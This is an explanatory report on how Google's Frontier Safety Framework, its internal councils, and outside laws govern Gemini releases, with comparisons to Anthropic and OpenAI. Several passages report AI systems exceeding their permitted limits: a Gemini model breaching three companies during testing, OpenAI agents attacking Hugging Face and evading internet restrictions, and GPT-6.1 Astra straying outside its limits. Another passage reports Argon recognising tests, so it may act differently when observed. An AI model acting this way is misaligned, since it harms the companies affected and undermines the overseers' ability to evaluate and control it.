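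The threat of a lawsuit can still influence directors before anyone sues. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Alphabet's $500 Million Settlement Shows Need for Risk Oversight* (2025) said the 2025 settlement should prompt companies to make sure their boards actively monitor risks. An Alphabet director who takes that advice has a personal reason to ask what Gemini's testers found. But after getting an answer, the director can lawfully vote to release the model.

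## Internal safety rules and who can stop a release

Lawsuits usually come after the harm is done. Before a release, Google's own staff and executives are the people who can hold back a Gemini model, and they mostly work under rules the company wrote. The Frontier Safety Framework contains the rules for the worst dangers, such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks.

### What the framework looks for

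Google published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. Version 3.1, dated April 17, 2026 (Google, 2026), was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

The framework sets thresholds for model capabilities. A model that reaches a critical capability level could contribute to severe harm if it has no safeguards. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels for harm that is "significant but not severe".

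| Threshold | What the model could do | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN), tracked | Help attackers with low to medium resources cause significant harm | None stated |
| CBRN, critical | Help the same attackers cause severe harm | 2+ |
| Cyber, critical | Help with major cyberattacks enough to add severe harm | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation, critical | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | 2+ |
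| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Evade basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control | None stated |
| AI research acceleration, critical | Make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| AI research automation, critical | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research institute, for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Someone who stole the weights could remove the model's safeguards and use all of its capabilities. Google added Level 2+ to the scale, with extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminals.

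Some of the thresholds are vague. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by frontierrisk, a member of the research group GovAI, points out that Google does not explain how a significant CBRN risk differs from a severe one. The commentary also says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth threshold.

### From a test result to a decision

Google tests a new frontier model against the thresholds before its first release outside the company. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

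Each critical level also has an alert threshold just below it to warn that a model may soon reach that level. When a model passes an alert threshold, staff analyse the danger and prepare a response plan. If they conclude that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan can include moving the alert threshold.

If a model reaches a tracked or critical level, staff add safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or monitoring accounts for misuse, and then assess the remaining risk. For a critical level, they must also write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level.

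Google may release the model outside the company only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted the remaining risk. On paper, that function can stop a release, but Google does not say which person or committee it is. As frontierrisk notes, Google also does not explain how it settles disagreements between teams.

The people who decide whether to release a model have a lot of discretion, because Google has set no numerical limit on acceptable risk. They may consider what other companies have already released. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little danger.

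That reasoning makes sense for a single release, since an attacker who can already get help elsewhere gains little from Gemini. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for all. Google partly acknowledges this, writing that some safeguards help society only if the whole industry adopts them.

The framework also has several exceptions:

- Google can skip the full assessment for a small, private release if the governance function accepts the risk.
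- It can use weaker security than it recommends if it judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches what other companies give similar models.
- For the CBRN, cyber and manipulation thresholds, it does not have to finish the release safeguards before its own staff use the model.
- It can keep developing a model that is too dangerous to release, as long as it judges the security around the weights to be adequate.

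Google's rules are stricter for the AI research and stealth thresholds, where the governance function must also approve high-risk uses inside the company, such as letting a model automate AI research. Internal use matters because an AI system that helps build its successor could cause harm without reaching a customer.

Google does not mention Alphabet's board in the framework's 20 pages. It refers to "escalation procedures" without saying where they end. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to tell the government, but it has not said it aims to tell the directors.

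Google reviews the framework at least once a year and can change it at any time without asking shareholders or an outside body. Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review each new version. An executive who wanted to release a model the rules seemed to forbid could therefore argue that the remaining risk was acceptable, rely on an exception or try to get the rules changed.

The latest changes have mostly made the framework stricter. frontierrisk calls version 3.1 a meaningful improvement because of its earlier thresholds and higher security standard. However, Google made it less clear who is in charge. Version 2.0, from February 2025, gave three internal councils as examples of bodies that would approve a response plan, but version 3.1 doesn't name any.

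### The councils and the people above them

Two of those councils belong to Google DeepMind. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and projects against Google's AI Principles, and the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks. The third was Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. Google has not published a rule preventing Pichai from overruling any of them, and none is publicly known to have blocked a Gemini release.

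The councils' independence is limited because their members work for the company whose products they review. The people who ran the laboratory also helped write its rules. Google DeepMind (2025) listed Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive, and Helen King, who co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, among those who led the version 2.0 revision.

In August 2026, Google planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of Google DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, which also handles lobbying. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), some people inside the company worried that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models.

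The move could also help, because a team outside the laboratory does not depend on the executive who has to deliver Gemini on time. But the team now works alongside people whose job is to protect Google's political interests, and it may hear about problems later than it would if it sat with the researchers.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over from Hassabis that month, is the executive closest to each release. Pichai made him responsible for the Gemini app and "all aspects of model development", according to Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*. He reports directly to Pichai, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*. He can probably delay a model on his own authority, but Pichai will blame him if Gemini falls behind.

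Kavukcuoglu works in California alongside Sergey Brin, according to insider.gr's *Google*, a Greek summary of Financial Times reporting. Hassabis, now also Alphabet's chief scientist, can still object to a release, and many people would listen. But he no longer runs the laboratory day to day.

Researchers below them can warn against a decision but cannot block it. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned in 2026 after trying to stop Google from giving the US military broad permission to use its models. He says he failed, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*.

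### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google published the card about three weeks later. TechCrunch reported that experts said it had too little detail for them to judge the model's risks, and that it did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. Google published a fuller version at the end of April.

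Google argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an experimental release and that it would publish full documentation when the model became generally available. It also said it had tested the model for safety before releasing it. But the public was already using the model, so the "experimental" label did little to limit who could misuse it.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise it had made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google and other companies had agreed there to be open about how they assess the risks of their frontier models. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, organised the letter. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

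Commercial priorities seem to have decided the timing. Google wanted user feedback and a strong model on the market, and it let the public safety report wait. The delay does not show that Google skipped the safety tests. But Google later reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and outsiders had good reason to want that information at release.

### Why Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro

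Gemini 3.5 Pro was due in June 2026, but Google never released it. Observers were still waiting for the model when Hassabis stepped down in August, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 instead.

The weakness in coding that Reuters reported suggests that the problem was quality. In *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Nolan (2026) linked the laboratory's restructuring to model delays and a series of senior departures.

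The case shows that Google can hold back its most important AI product for months when executives see a reason to. Alphabet's shares fell 4% on the day it announced the leadership changes, but the founders and Pichai kept their jobs. A safety delay of the same length would therefore be possible, though harder to justify inside the company, because managers can easily compare coding scores but can argue about a danger that testers cannot rule out.

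### The staged release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program. The company said it needed to release such a capable model in phases, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Argon can find and fix serious software flaws without human help, which could also help an attacker.

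The defenders and Google's internal teams received a version without cyber guardrails. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* reported that Google wanted to strengthen its protections before releasing the model to everyone else. It was working on defences against misuse and hidden instructions that hijack a model, on monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and on the isolated environments in which models run.

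Dragan and Popa (2026), Google's two safety leads for the model, explained the company's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on October 13. Google released the model more widely at about the same time, so it had held the model back from most customers for roughly two weeks.

The safety report for Gemini 4 Argon was far more thorough than the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Thezvi, who quotes its main findings in *Gemini 4 Argon*, says it has 217 pages. Google could not rule out that Argon without safeguards was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information, or the tracked level for stealth. Google also concluded in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that AI was not yet significantly accelerating its AI research from end to end, although it had automated some parts.

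Mowshowitz found Argon reasonably well behaved, but the report frustrated him because he often could not tell what a score meant. He also noted that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did. This weakens any system of thresholds, since a model may behave better when it detects a test than it would in real use.

More broadly, he criticises the practice of running many tests and then making an overall judgement about the results. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely in one that only wants to appear safe. The major laboratories' decisions have seemed reasonable to him so far, "but no one is willing to commit to anything".

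Google decided which customers got Argon first based on safety, the clearest recent case of the company giving up some revenue for that reason. But the delay was short, and Google could still publicize the model and its test scores. The company may also have had political reasons. It was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models, and The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* suggests that Google wanted to avoid the kind of conflict Anthropic had with Washington.

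It is not publicly known who made the decision, or whether anyone at Google wanted to release the model to everyone immediately. The company may have restricted Argon without any dispute between safety staff and product teams.

### The test that reached real companies

In May 2026, a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies while an outside organisation was testing it. This was confirmed only in September. Such tests are not supposed to affect anyone who has not agreed to take part.

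The incident is not known to have led to any release decision. Google kept launching Gemini models over the summer, including 3.8 Flash at the start of September. The public did not know there was a decision to make, so it could not see whether one was based on safety, quality or commercial concerns.

The framework gave Google little reason to disclose the incident sooner. Google's stated aim of informing the government applies only when a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Google also promises to learn from incidents after a release, but it does not promise to tell the public about them by any deadline.

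It can make sense to wait, because the affected companies need time to secure their systems and an early announcement could help other attackers. But customers who adopted Gemini in the meantime and shareholders who voted on AI oversight in June could not take the incident into account.

### Google's answer to calls for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it.

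Hassabis had already proposed a different plan in July, which was to create a US-led standards body for frontier AI. He suggested that developers voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. The reviews would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and attempts by AI agents to get around their safeguards, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. He thought the reviews could later become mandatory.

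Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, was disappointed that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a model proved dangerous. This is the proposal's main weakness, because a 30-day review gives evaluators time to find a problem but protects the public only if someone can then extend the delay.

Four days after Amodei's essay, Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum for their own and outside researchers (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). Its first essays proposed independent tests and, if necessary, a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced models, according to *Google DeepMind lance un institut dédié aux enjeux de l’AGI* (24matins, 2026).

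Google would lose less by slowing down if its rivals did the same, but requiring a "coordinated" slowdown lets it keep going whenever one of them refuses. An essay from a research forum also does not bind the company.

Google has since made two more concrete commitments. Pichai signed the White House accord on outside audits and board oversight, and Google gave the government access to Argon while still expanding its release. Either could delay a release if evaluators found a serious problem, but neither by itself obliges Google to slow down. In July, Pichai was planning to release new models almost monthly.

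### Would a different structure have stopped more?

Two of Google's main competitors have legal structures that are supposed to let a mission override profit. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company but hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a majority of its directors. DeepMind's founders sought similar protection in their failed talks with Alphabet.

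Anthropic's trustees cannot stop a release themselves. They would have to choose directors willing to stop it, or replace directors who were not. A large enough majority of the company's shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

The trust's record on safety is mixed. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The trustees did not prevent the change. In August, Anthropic announced it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, but the trustees are not known to have ordered this.

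Google invested $10 billion in Anthropic in April 2026 and plans to add up to $30 billion if Anthropic meets certain targets, according to Engadget. Alphabet can therefore profit from a laboratory that has a safety trust, although its own laboratory does not have one.

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business and can remove them. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand further safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own rules would allow the release. OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California require directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns when they decide on safety.

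No committee at Alphabet has a comparable published power. But OpenAI's foundation and company are less separate than they appear, because most members of the foundation's board also sat on the company's board when the structure took effect in October 2025.

OpenAI paused some of its work several times in 2026. In July, a group of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After another agent got around internet restrictions on September 20, OpenAI paused further training and use of its most capable models with outside tools.

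OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests. The decision left OpenAI without the new product, at least for a time, which is a clearer sacrifice than Google's two-week restriction on Argon.

OpenAI's governance structure may still have had little to do with the pauses. The company acted after its agents had broken into real systems, when any company would have faced pressure from customers, regulators and its own staff. The company announced the pauses, and its safety committee is not publicly known to have ordered any of them. Google, which has no such committee, restricted its own model in the same autumn.

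OpenAI's history also shows how hard it is to use formal power against a successful business. In November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed Altman. He returned within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

But a committee can influence managers without issuing an order. If OpenAI's executives expected the committee to halt GPT-6.1 Astra, they had a reason to shelve it first. The structure would also matter more if managers wanted to release a profitable model and no public incident had made them cautious, which has not happened yet. OpenAI's committee and Google's governance function could both refuse, but everyone on Google's presumably works for Pichai.

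### Laws that Alphabet's owners cannot waive

Page and Brin can change almost any rule inside Alphabet, but three outside laws on frontier AI apply whatever they want.

| Law | When it applies | Main duties | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Test for and reduce systemic risks, protect the model, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
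| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new frontier models, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The European law is by far the strongest. A fine of three per cent of Alphabet's 2025 revenue would be about $12 billion. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, so it can stop a release in the EU even if everyone at Alphabet supports the release. Google could still sell the model elsewhere.

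Google has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing the largest risks. They can give it to a board committee, but an independent internal council may also be enough, so the code does not guarantee that Alphabet's directors are involved.

The American fines are tiny by comparison. Alphabet took in $1 million of revenue about every 80 seconds in 2025. California's law matters more for making Google's own framework legally binding. If Google released a model without the approval the framework calls for, the state's attorney general could sue.

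Google still writes the framework, however, and can include enough exceptions to make it hard to violate. The company can also amend the framework, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. Neither state requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

California's deadline for reporting incidents would probably not have brought the May break-ins to light. The law mostly covers events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways, except during tests.

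The same law requires large developers to let staff who work on catastrophic risks report them anonymously, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. If Google LLC rather than Alphabet counts as the developer, the law might require it to share the reports only with its own directors and officers, though those officers include Pichai and Walker.
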